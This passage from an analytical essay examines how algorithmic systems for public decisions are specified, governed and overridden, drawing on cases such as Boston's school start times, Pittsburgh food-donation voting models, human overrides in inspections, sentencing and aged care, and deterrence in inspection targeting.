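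In late 2016 the district began asking the public what it valued, and the next year it held a contest to design new bus routes and start times. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won. According to the law professor Ellen Goodman's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), published in The Regulatory Review, the district wanted start times that were fair, cheap to serve by bus, later for high schools, and earlier for elementary schools, with allowances for children with special needs. Officials had also considered "minimizing overall change in the system", but the article reports that the other goals took priority.

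The plan was projected to do most of what the district had asked for. The share of secondary students starting after 8:00 would rise from 27 to over 94 per cent, and the share of elementary pupils leaving after 4:00 would fall from 33 to 15 per cent. About 54 per cent of students in each major racial group would start between 8:00 and 9:00. Under the old schedule, 39 per cent of white students did, and white students were the only group for whom this was the most common time to start. The district could save up to $15 million a year. The school committee approved the policy on 6 December 2017.

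Then families saw the new times for their own schools. The plan changed the start time of 84 per cent of schools, and 17 elementary schools faced a shift of two hours or more, some from 9:30 to 7:15. Karp, a father at one of the schools, complained in the newspaper column *BPS Parent* that the number of elementary schools starting at 7:15 would rise from 6 to 29. Their pupils would finish in the early afternoon, and working parents would have to pay for more after-school care. The council representing parents of children with special needs heard about the new times only two days before the announcement.

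Nearly 9,000 people signed a petition against the plan, and five city councillors asked the district to reconsider. The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, also objected, although the plan was supposed to help Black students. It argued that parents of colour would find it hardest to adjust because they were more likely to have low-wage jobs with inflexible hours. On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the plan. He wrote that it had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended", according to GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017). WHDH's *Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback* reports that he maintained the existing times contained "institutional inequities". The district kept the new bus routes, which save an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year.

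### Why Boston's plan failed

Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, co-signed an article that supported the protesters and blamed the city's political process, but he changed his mind. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, he recalls that the MIT team later showed him a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all of them were white, in a district where about 15 per cent of students are. He came to think that the plan was better for most families, and that people would have agreed if they had understood what it was meant to achieve.

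The NAACP opposed the schedule for a different reason. The district had checked whether start times were equally good for each racial group, whereas the NAACP was asking how hard it would be for each group to adjust to them. A 7:15 start is a nuisance for a lawyer who can rearrange her morning, but a cleaner on a fixed shift may lose her job over it. The schedule could therefore meet the district's measure of fairness and still fail the NAACP's, and explaining the district's measure more clearly would not have changed that.

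Goodman blames the process, in which about 10,000 students, relatives and staff took part in 17 meetings and other outreach but discussed their values only in the abstract. They could not try out the model or see what each goal would mean for their own school. If they had been able to, she thinks, they might have accepted less equity in exchange for more stability. She also concedes that the people who lose from any redistribution will probably object, however well officials explain it. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) goes further and calls the dispute a fundamentally human conflict that no amount of computing power could solve.

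Each of these accounts is partly true, but the most direct cause was that the district left disruption, which families cared about, off its list of goals. Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, proposed that no school's start time should have to change by more than an hour from one year to the next. The MIT team could presumably have added this constraint and shown how much it would raise spending and reduce equity. Whether families would have accepted the result is unknown. The case supports participation, but it also shows that a large consultation can miss the goal that matters most to people if they can't see what they are agreeing to.

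Two of the MIT researchers, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, tried a different approach in San Francisco with Zhen Lian of Yale. According to UVA Darden, the University of Virginia's business school, they used a rougher estimate of bus costs so the computer could produce a schedule in tens of seconds instead of 30 minutes. They then narrowed the options to a few thousand good ones and built a spreadsheet where users ticked the constraints they wanted. The district chose new times by April 2021 and saved nearly $5.5 million a year. In a survey a year later, a majority of the elementary school parents and staff who responded seem to have approved.

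San Francisco had advantages that Boston lacked. A state law required later starts, and the schools were teaching online, so families had no current routine to disrupt. It is also unclear how many families were involved. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) lists parents and principals among the tools' users, but UVA Darden describes the tools as being for policymakers.

### Models that vote on food donations

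Lee and colleagues let participants determine the formula itself. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food from shops and other donors. When a donor calls, a dispatcher picks a recipient organisation, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives the food there. Dispatchers could face more than 100 donations on a busy day. They tended to pick organisations they had used recently, so 20 per cent of the recipients got 70 per cent of the donations. The charity wanted to send more food where the need was greatest, but this might mean longer drives.

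The 23 participants were three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six people from donors. They built the system in the following steps.

1. The researchers chose eight factors, based on earlier interviews. They included travel time, the poverty rate where the recipient's clients live, and the number of weeks since its last donation.
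2. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of invented recipients and chose which should get a donation. Software then found the weights that best explained the choices. The resulting model was an additive score, like the one decision analysts use, but the participant never had to state a weight.
3. Fifteen participants also wrote their own points system. They looked at how their two models scored the same cases, and chose the one that represented them better. Ten kept the model that the software had learned and five kept their own rules.
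4. For every donation, each person's model ranks all the eligible recipients. The system combines the rankings using the Borda rule. With m recipients, first place earns m − 1 points, second place m − 2, and last place none, and the recipient with the most points wins.
5. Some votes count for more. Participants thought that the charity's staff should have 46 per cent of the voting power on average, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. Each member of staff therefore had about five times the influence of each person from a recipient organisation.
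6. The dispatcher sees the top twelve recipients, with an explanation of how each group ranked them, and makes the final choice.

The voting approach came from *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), which applied it to dilemmas for self-driving cars. Lee and colleagues tested the food version on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had allocated over five months in 2018.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Voting models |
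|---|---|---|
| Gini index (0 = every recipient gets the same, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Donations going to the half of recipients who got the fewest | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The system spread food more evenly, sent it to poorer areas and did not lengthen the trips. But dispatchers working from memory are a weak baseline, since even picking recipients at random brought the Gini index down to 32. A formula written by the staff alone might have done as well as the voting models, so the test shows that participants can produce a good rule, but not that their participation made it good. It also couldn't show whether volunteers would have accepted the new trips.

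All the participants said that taking part made the algorithm seem fairer, and it made eight of them more sympathetic towards the charity. One volunteer trusted the charity less, because she discovered that the staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, the factors she cared about most.

### Averaging weights and counting votes

The charity could have averaged everyone's weights and applied a single formula, which can lead to a different choice. In an invented example, three pantry managers weight need at 60 per cent and closeness at 40 per cent, while two drivers weight need at 10 per cent and closeness at 90 per cent. The average weight on need is (3 × 60 + 2 × 10) / 5 = 40 per cent.

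| Pantry | Need | Closeness | Each manager's score | Each driver's score | Score with average weights | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilltop | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 6 |
| Riverside | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 7 |
| Station | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 2 |

Suppose at first that only Hilltop and Riverside can take the food. Hilltop wins a vote by three to two, but Riverside wins if the charity averages the weights. The average reflects how strongly people feel, and the drivers care much more about the choice than the managers do. But averaging also lets people gain by exaggerating. If the managers claimed to care only about need, the average weight on need would rise to 64 per cent and Hilltop would win. The charity could instead take the median weight, which is 60 per cent, so that nobody could gain by exaggerating. This works neatly only with two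 goals, because then there is only one weight to settle.

If Station can also take the food, Riverside beats Hilltop in the Borda vote by 7 points to 6. Adding Station changes the result even though everyone prefers Riverside to Station. The managers all put Riverside second, which earns it three extra points, while the drivers put Hilltop last.

A cleverer voting rule cannot remove every problem of this kind. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet three modest conditions:

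- if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group;
- the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two;
- no single person's ranking always decides.

The Borda rule breaks the second condition, as Station shows. Deciding each pair of options by majority vote meets all three conditions, but the group ranking may then be inconsistent. For example, three people might rank three options in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY. Two of them then prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X.

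Voters can also gain by misreporting their rankings. If the three managers pretend to prefer Station to Riverside, Hilltop wins with 6 points, ahead of Station with 5 and Riverside with 4. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that any rule for choosing a single winner from three or more options sometimes rewards misreporting, unless one person decides everything or some options can never win. Lee and colleagues reply that a participant's model votes on many unpredictable future donations, so it would be almost impossible to benefit from a false answer. This seems right for elaborate schemes such as promoting Station, but a driver who wants shorter trips might still gain by answering every question as if only distance mattered.

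Arrow's theorem means that whoever picks the voting rule influences the result. It doesn't justify leaving the choice of goals to a manager, since that gives up the condition that no single person decides. Participants in Pittsburgh approved of the Borda rule, though three of them found it hard to think of an alternative.

### Who takes part

Critics say the people who come forward are seldom typical of the people affected. Apart from the staff, Lee and colleagues' participants had answered an email from the charity. All but one were white, and nearly all who gave their education had a degree. The people who eat the food had the most at stake but took no part, for understandable reasons. They generally don't know how the food reaches them, and the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the pantries spoke on their behalf. In Boston, the families who gained from the plan had less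 reason to attend a meeting than those who lost.

Organisers can recruit people from groups that rarely volunteer, and pay them for their time, rather than rely on an open invitation. Ito recommends deliberative polling, in which a representative sample of residents debates a policy for several days. Defenders can also point out that a few managers are even less representative than a roomful of volunteers, although managers, unlike volunteers, usually answer to somebody. That accountability was little comfort in Boston, where the mayor appoints the school committee. Education Next's *Not So Apolitical, After All* quotes an organiser of the parents' campaign who felt that the committee wasn't accountable to families.

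### Consultation without power

Participation can also make a decision look legitimate after managers have made it. Boston surveyed parents, who mostly wanted start times between 8:00 and 9:00, and then moved many schools to 7:15. One parent told the school committee, "you can't ask us what we want, then do what you want". *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) argues that projects described as participatory vary widely and share no principles. "Participatory" can describe a survey that officials are free to ignore or a vote that binds them.

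A practical test of whether people set the goals or only gave advice is whether different answers from them would have led to a different decision. In Pittsburgh, different answers would have changed the ranking, although the researchers selected the factors and the dispatcher could choose any recipient on the list. Lee and colleagues accept that an organisation may prefer to keep control and treat what people tell it as advice. They think this can still build trust, provided the organisation tells people how it used their contributions.

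Few recent projects seem to have given participants control over a model in use. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) combines components from many contributors and suggests that they could govern the result by a Borda vote, but the researchers assembled and ran the systems themselves. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), six participants mapped who controls an algorithmic system called Avola, adding people and institutions missing from the map the researchers had drawn from a public register. Such mapping is a good way to find omitted payoffs, but somebody with authority still has to act on the map. The new weights for donor lungs, for example, took effect before the public had finished commenting on them.

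*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a case in which participants had more power. A committee of citizens chose the project categories that mattered to them, and these became parameters in the formula that determined which projects got money. The formula divides a budget and doesn't predict anything, so it avoids the hardest part of specifying a model's target. Still, the case shows that members of the public can set a parameter with real consequences.

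### Majorities and minorities

A fair vote can still treat a small group badly. Karp's daughter was fed by tube overnight and needed medicine before school, so an early start would have been far harder for her family than for most. Families like hers would lose almost any vote among all Boston parents. Extra votes would help them only if they got enough to win, and somebody would have to decide how many that is.

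Organisers can exclude some questions from the vote. Boston could have guaranteed that no child with complex medical needs would start before 8:00, and let parents vote on the rest. Lee and colleagues similarly suggest requiring participants' choices to respect principles everyone can accept. Such rules protect minorities in the same way as the limits in the previous section.

*Komitee Equal Shares* builds on a voting rule called the Method of Equal Shares, which gives each voter an equal part of the budget. A project goes ahead if its supporters can pay for it out of their parts. Suppose 100 residents have $100,000 to spend, and 20 of them want a $20,000 wheelchair ramp. They can buy it whatever the other 80 think, whereas under simple majority voting the 80 could spend everything on a car park. If the ramp cost $40,000, though, its 20 supporters would need help from the majority. A health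 department could similarly let a district with a tenth of the population direct a tenth of the department's inspections.

Some people may want no model at all. *Power to the People?* (2022) counts abstaining as a form of participation. In Amsterdam, a body representing the people affected shared the concerns that led the city council to end Smart Check. A vote on how much weight to give travel time or poverty doesn't let people reject the model, so the organisers would first have to ask whether to build it.

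## The case against full specification: discretion and refusal

Better targets, weights, limits and votes all produce a written instruction for a computer to follow. Some critics think no such instruction, however carefully drafted, can contain everything a health department wants. Some of them would give the model a narrow job, such as predicting violations, and rely on inspectors to override its recommendations when something else matters more. Others would not build such models at all, at least for decisions about people.

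### Why contracts have gaps

Economists know this problem from contracts. A complete contract would state what each side must do in every circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise omits exceptions that both sides assume. Neither expects the farmer to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas.

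People leave such gaps for several reasons. Nobody can think of every circumstance, and covering even the foreseeable ones takes time. Some things matter to the parties but would be impossible to prove in court. Sometimes the parties expect to know more later and would rather decide then. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that most of these reasons also apply when a designer writes an objective for a machine, so misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

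Incomplete contracts work because people fill in the gaps. Suppose an employer pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day there is a vase in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around the vase because she knows she might have to pay for it or lose her job, and would feel bad about breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over. A general instruction to leave things undisturbed would not be enough, because the vase doesn't matter if the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need.

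More detailed instructions can even make the result worse, because people neglect whatever the measure leaves out. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that an employer may then do better to pay a fixed salary than to tie pay to what it can measure, for example when a school can measure test scores but not creative problem-solving. Likewise, a health department that can count violations but can't measure how well its inspectors advise owners may do better not to judge them by the count.

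Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build machines that can consult a community's laws and customs, as the worker does. They don't conclude that people should override machines. The argument for overrides is that inspectors can already consult those laws and customs. For example, an inspector who arrives during a funeral lunch can come back the next day, even though nobody listed funerals as an exception.

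Economic theory also suggests that, when a contract doesn't cover a decision, authority should go to the party whose choices in such cases most affect the joint result. This favours inspectors if most of what matters is visible only in the kitchen, and head office if the main problem is that inspectors apply different standards. In a model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss, the possibility of being overruled by a well-informed boss gives an employee less reason to find things out.

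### Goals that people leave vague

In a 2020 article in *Science*, Diane Coyle and Adrian Weller gave a political reason for leaving goals incomplete. A machine-learning system needs an explicit objective, but policymakers often keep their objectives vague so that people with different values can support the same policy. One councillor may want more restaurant inspections to protect diners, while another wants them to protect honest owners from competitors who save money on cleaning. Both can vote for more inspections as long as they don't have to agree on how much preventing illness matters compared with stopping unfair competition.

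Decision analysts would answer that a vague goal only leaves the choice to an unelected inspector. Coyle and Weller accept much of this, and expect that wider use of machine learning may require public debate about the weights. Vagueness does little harm when both councillors would choose the same restaurants. But when they disagree, someone has to decide, and a vague goal makes it harder to find out who decided and how.

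### How to tell a good override from a bad one

Discretion helps only if people use it well, and whether they do is hard to judge from the model's own target. In the four-restaurant example, a model that ranks by the chance of a violation recommends A and C. One inspector visits D instead of A because she knows that D caters for big parties, while another replaces A with B because B is on his way home.

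| Override | Change in expected violations found | Change in illnesses prevented |
|---|---|---|
| D instead of A | −0.40 | +0.24 |
| B instead of A | −0.30 | −0.24 |

The first inspector made the worse decision as measured by violations, but she was the only one of the two who improved on the model in preventing illness. So a study can find that overrides reduce performance on the target without showing that they were mistakes. An inspector who says she was pursuing another goal still needs evidence that she achieved it.

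Nor is it enough to count good and bad overrides. If a good one gains g, a bad one loses l, and a share q of them are good, allowing overrides pays when q × g is greater than (1 − q) × l, or

q > l / (g + l).

If a good override prevents three times as much harm as a bad one causes, discretion is worth allowing as long as more than a quarter of overrides are good.

### City inspectors who ignored the list

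*Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) evaluates a city inspections department's pilot of two algorithms for choosing which restaurants to inspect. The simpler algorithm ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations. The other was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, trained on past violations and Yelp reviews. The researchers gave inspectors the restaurants that each algorithm ranked as riskiest, along with those the inspectors would have chosen as usual, to guide their work over four periods of about eleven days.

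Both algorithms predicted violations substantially better than the inspectors did, but decisions did not improve, because the inspectors often overrode the recommendations. They did this partly to serve the department's other goals, but Kim and colleagues found that the overrides did not substantially advance those goals overall. The omitted goals therefore help explain why the inspectors overrode the algorithms, without showing that they were right to do so. The pilot was short, and it may have missed benefits that were hard to measure.

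The result also qualifies the claim that Yelp reviews could let Boston do the same work with 40 per cent fewer inspectors. That figure was a calculation of what such a model could achieve if inspectors acted on it, which departments seldom require. Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022) interviewed 29 departments for a preliminary version of the study. Many had run similar pilots, and all of them left considerable authority with their staff.

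### Young defendants in Virginia

In 2002 Virginia introduced a score for use in felony sentencing that estimated how likely a defendant was to reoffend. Judges remained free to ignore it. According to The Washington Informer, researchers examined tens of thousands of felony convictions from 2000 to 2004 and found that judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores. But *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

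Age accounts for part of this. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so they get high scores, but the judges systematically treated them more leniently than their scores suggested. The judges also cared about blame, and the score measured only risk. Courts have long regarded youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider a 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old who commits the same crime.

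This is the best evidence here that overrides can serve an omitted goal, because the judges departed from the score in the direction we would expect if they were following a familiar legal principle. Careless judges would have made mistakes in both directions. The safety gain is then missing partly because the judges applied a principle that many people accept.

But the overrides did not fully protect that principle. The Washington Informer reports that after the change, defendants under 23 were 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were 12 per cent longer than those of their older peers. Judges were lenient compared with the score, but the score still led them to give more weight to risk. An organisation that gives its staff a narrow model and the freedom to ignore it should expect the model to have some of the same influence on their decisions.

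Some goals are missing from a specification only because nobody included them. Virginia could have addressed this one by removing age from the score or subtracting points for defendants under 23. Either change would have been crude, since judges also consider maturity and upbringing, but it would have covered much of what they seem to have been correcting by hand.

### Shop managers and bail judges

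Other overrides look more like habit. At the fashion retailer Zara, a system recommends price cuts for clearance sales, and managers can accept or change them. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied the managers' decisions over seven clearance campaigns (the count comes from IESE's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations*, 2023). They say managers lack trust in such tools and so stick with what they already do.

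Managers followed the system's price recommendations more often after Zara changed what they saw on the screen, without structurally changing how the system calculated prices. UCLA Anderson Review concludes that such a system has to emphasise the company's goal, in this case higher revenue. If managers had been overriding the system because its formula left out something important, a new display should have made little difference. The new display may have led a few managers to abandon sound judgements about their own markets, but most of the increase probably came from managers who had misunderstood or distrusted the recommendations.

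Averages can hide large differences between people. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat it on both accuracy and fairness.

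Accuracy here is measured by misconduct before trial, so releasing a risky defendant because he was caring for a sick child would count as an error. That may excuse some of the 90 per cent, but it is hard to believe that most judges were pursuing a consistent goal whose effects looked random. The finding is a reason to check each judge's record before deciding how much discretion to allow, and to ask the best judges what they notice.

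### Child-welfare workers with a different question

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers at a child-abuse hotline decide whether to investigate a report with the help of a score from 1 to 20, which predicts whether a court will remove the child from home within two years. Anna Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed these workers for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). The workers mainly wanted to know whether the child was safe now, which they saw as a different question, so a low score did not reassure them when a caller described an injured toddler.

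They also had information that the model lacked, such as whether the caller was a parent in a custody dispute with a reason to exaggerate. Some of their disagreements with the score therefore came from having a different goal, and others from having better information about the same goal. Still others may have been mistakes. The county had told workers little about how the model worked, so they had to guess what raised a score. Some also felt pressure not to disagree with the model too often.

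Studies of the county's records suggest that workers' discretion did some good. For a time, a technical fault made the tool show wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although they could not see the correct one. In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues estimated that following the tool alone would have produced a 20 per cent gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9 per cent. Narrowing the gap served a goal that the tool left out, though it does not prove that workers investigated the right families.

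### An Australian tool that assessors could not override

Australia has recently tried the opposite arrangement in its Support at Home programme, which began in November 2025 and pays for help that lets older people stay out of nursing homes. An assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers in a form called the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. A second algorithm rates how urgent the case is.

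The ANAO, Australia's national audit office, describes the funding algorithm as rules-based. Experts estimated from applicants' answers how much support they would need, rather than training a predictive model on outcomes. This makes the case more relevant to the argument about specification, because officials tried to write down in advance what every applicant should get.

HelloCare (2025) reports that guidance from May 2025 still allowed assessors to adjust the result, but the manual for November did not. Documents released by the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) limit overrides to short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care, and to places in nursing homes. Assessors should not use them to move somebody from level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support.

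The department wanted "consistent and equitable outcomes", which is a serious reason. Two people with the same needs should not get different amounts because one had a more generous assessor. An assessor also sees only the person in front of her. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that over 106,000 people are waiting for their approved level of help, so money that goes to one applicant may delay help for another.

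The evidence for removing human judgement was much weaker. The department pointed out that the algorithm drew on more than 22,000 trial assessments. But Taylor Fry, the consultants who reviewed the trial data, had mainly considered whether the data could support a system that worked alongside human funding decisions. They had not examined whether the system would perform well enough if no person made the final decision. Assessors had used the scales for incontinence and depression in under 3 per cent of the trial assessments, probably because few people met the criteria. There was therefore little data on some of the applicants with unusual needs, the people an override would be most likely to help.

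In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, found that the department had administered the aged-care assessment system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that he found assessors had no legal power to change a result, even when they considered it clinically inappropriate. Public information did not adequately explain how assessors' answers produced a result. The department cited its trials and 200,000 later assessments, but the Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

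His investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or measure how often they were wrong. About 800 people had asked for a review by the time of the Hindustan Times article, but not all of them will have been right, and others may not have known how to ask. According to the same article, neighbouring levels differ by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year, so even a low error rate could matter a great deal to the people affected.

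The Ombudsman recommended that officials be able to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. A Senate committee has also called for clinicians to have this power. The government plans a narrower measure, which would allow a review only in exceptional circumstances and should begin in January 2027. An independent review of the algorithms is due in the first half of that year.

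A ban on overrides also deprives the department of information. Every time an assessor moves someone from level 3 to level 4 and records why, the department learns about a possible gap in its rules. If she can't change the level, she has less reason to ask about anything that isn't on the form, as Aghion and Tirole's model would predict. If the department instead required a written reason and checked a sample of overrides each month, it could keep most of its consistency and learn whether its assessors are more like the best bail judges or the other 90 per cent.

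### Refusing to build the model

Letting people override a model makes sense only if the model is worth having. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that in many cases it isn't. They use "predictive optimization" for systems that make decisions about individuals using a machine-learned rule based on a prediction of what they will do or what will happen to them. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, and chose eight consequential applications to study closely, including tools that predict crime by defendants awaiting trial, child maltreatment, job performance, college dropout and loan default.

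Developers claim that such systems are accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues identify seven flaws that undermine these claims. They find that the flaws recur across the applications and are hard to fix by redesigning the software. The table pairs each flaw with the human decision that a model would replace.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Do people have the same flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions are not decisions | A correct forecast does not show which action would help | Often, though a person can choose among several actions |
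| The target is not the goal | The model predicts arrests when the court cares about crime | Partly, since people also chase what managers measure |
| The training data do not match the setting | A model from one county fails in another, or becomes out of date | Yes, though people may notice that something has changed |
| Outcomes are hard to predict | Much of what happens to people depends on events nobody can foresee | Yes, and they often predict worse |
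| Accuracy differs between groups | Errors fall more heavily on some people | Yes |
| Decisions are hard to contest | People cannot find out why they lost or what would change the result | Less, if the decision maker has to give reasons |
| People adapt to the rule | Applicants learn what raises a score | Yes, but one rule is easier to learn than many people's habits |

None of these objections is new on its own, and many supporters of prediction would accept several of them, but the argument depends on combining them. A developer who corrects the target may still have a model that predicts poorly, and one who adds a proper appeals process loses some of the savings that justified automation. Wang and colleagues therefore place the burden of proof on the developer, and offer 27 questions that critics can use to challenge a particular system.

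In 2022, Wang and colleagues concluded that these flaws made such systems "presumptively illegitimate". In the 2024 version, they wrote instead that the flaws cause predictive optimization "to fail on its own terms". The later wording is easier to defend, because someone who has no objection in principle to judging people by predictions can still ask whether a tool delivers what its developer promised.

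### Are people any better?

Abandoning a flawed model does not protect anyone if the human process that replaces it is worse, and human decision makers have most of the same flaws. Without a model, somebody still has to decide whom to detain, and that person also makes predictions, with less data and no error rate that anyone can check. Amsterdam's caseworkers needlessly investigated women more often than men, and most bail judges made things worse when they overrode an algorithm.

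This is a good reply to anyone who rejects a model simply because it makes mistakes. It is weaker against the demand that developers prove their case, for two reasons.

Organisations that replace human judgement with the same model start making the same mistakes instead of different ones. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 30 per cent of good applicants, and their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that all five refuse the same good applicant is 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400. If they all switch to the same model, which wrongly refuses only 20 per cent, one good applicant in five can't borrow from any of them. Real lenders' mistakes overlap, so the true difference is smaller, but a more accurate model can still leave more good applicants with nowhere to borrow. The department in Australia would reasonably call some of the variation between decision-makers unfair, but consistency helps applicants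 only if the rule is right.

The reply also leaves out alternatives to a model other than an expert guessing unaided. A department could draw lots, visit every restaurant in turn, or use a short public rule, such as giving priority to kitchens that failed their last inspection. A lottery needs no target and is hard to game. In the example of the four restaurants, choosing two at random prevents an average of 2.04 illnesses. Ranking by violations prevents more, but ranking by expected illness prevents only 1.92, even with perfectly accurate predictions, because expected illness is the wrong quantity to predict.

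The fair test is therefore a trial that compares the model with both current practice and a simple rule, and measures outcomes for people as well as predictive accuracy. A developer whose model passes has met the burden of proof, even if the model still has flaws. Refusal is most convincing where an organisation can't run such a trial and a mistake can deprive someone of their liberty or their children. It is much less convincing for restaurant inspections, which arguably fall outside Wang and colleagues' definition. A wrong choice there usually takes up an owner's morning, and the department can find out within a year whether the list is any good.

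## Whether targeting the riskiest cases deters the others

A department usually judges its inspection list by counting the violations its inspectors find. This count doesn't measure deterrence, because prevented violations aren't recorded. A clean inspection report looks the same whether the owner always keeps a clean kitchen or scrubbed it last week because she expected a visit. A model trained on such reports will rate both kitchens as safe. If the department then sends its inspectors elsewhere, some owners may stop scrubbing.

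Deterrence is a harder kind of decision dependence than the one at the child-welfare hotline, where analysts could learn from the families that workers left alone. It changes the outcome even for restaurants that inspectors don't visit. Y(0), the outcome without an inspection, therefore has no single value, because it depends on how often the owner expects inspections.

Economists distinguish between *specific deterrence*, where a firm behaves better after its own inspection, and *general deterrence*, where firms behave better because they might be inspected, even if they never are. Specific deterrence may show up in a firm's later records. A department that stops visiting low-risk firms may weaken general deterrence.

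### Two groups of firms

Suppose a department can make 50 inspections a year and is responsible for two groups of 100 firms. The share of firms that commit a violation depends on q, the share of the group that inspectors visit:

group H: 0.30 − 0.04q

group L: 0.20 − 0.36q

Firms in group H commit more violations, and the prospect of an inspection barely deters them, perhaps because their buildings are old and repairs cost more than the fine. Firms in group L commit violations mostly when they think nobody will check. Inspectors find and correct every violation at the firms they visit.

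| Where the 50 inspections go | Committed in H | Committed in L | Committed in total | Found | Left after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in group H | 28 | 20 | 48 | 14 | 34 |
| All in group L | 30 | 2 | 32 | 1 | 31 |
| 25 in each group | 29 | 11 | 40 | 10 | 30 |

If inspectors follow a model that ranks firms by risk, they all go to group H, where they find 14 violations. Sending them all to group L uncovers only 1 violation but deters 18 there, and fewer violations are left at the end. Choosing 50 of the 200 firms by lot, which on average means 25 in each group, leaves the fewest.

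On average, one more inspection in a group removes

v(q) + s × (1 − q)

violations. Here v(q) is the group's violation rate, which is also the chance that the inspector finds something, and s is how steeply the rate falls as inspections increase (0.04 in group H and 0.36 in group L). The factor 1 − q is there because inspectors would have found and corrected some of the deterred violations anyway. The first inspection removes 0.34 violations in group H and 0.56 in group L, but inspection records show only v(q), which is 0.30 and 0.20.

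The department can also draw the wrong conclusion from its records. If it sends all its inspectors to group L for a year, they find a violation on 2 per cent of visits. A manager who sees this will probably send them back to group H, where the figure is 28 per cent. The violation rate in group L then rises from 2 to 20 per cent, but the records don't show the increase because no inspectors are visiting.

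Targeting can still be right in other cases. If the rate fell equally steeply in both groups, with s at 0.20, the department should make about 38 of its 50 inspections in group H. Ranking by risk fails when the firms most likely to break the rules are not the ones that respond most to the threat of a visit.

### Learning only where inspectors look

New York City's search for illegal conversions, in which landlords divide homes into smaller units and create a serious fire hazard, is a well-known success for targeting. Inspectors used to follow up the complaints that seemed most serious, and 13 per cent of the time they found conditions bad enough to order people out of the building. After analysts linked the city's data to predict which buildings were worst, the figure rose above 70 per cent. But this is a hit rate, like the 28 per cent in group H, so it does not show how many dangerous buildings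 remained, or whether landlords who expected no visit became more willing to break the law.

In *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026) begin with this example and then show that such data can be worth nothing. In their model, an inspector watches an area that switches between risky and safe spells. Landlords get opportunities to break the rules only in risky spells. The inspector learns about the current spell only by inspecting. Finding a violation proves that the spell is risky, and finding none makes her more confident that it is safe. If she stops inspecting, her estimate drifts back towards the long-run average, because conditions may have changed.

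Suppose half of all weeks fall in risky spells and half in safe ones. Without inspection, violations cost the city $2,000 a week in a risky spell and nothing in a safe one. Full inspection costs $600 a week and stops all violations. An inspector who ignores her data expects the city to lose $1,000 a week if she does nothing, so she always inspects.

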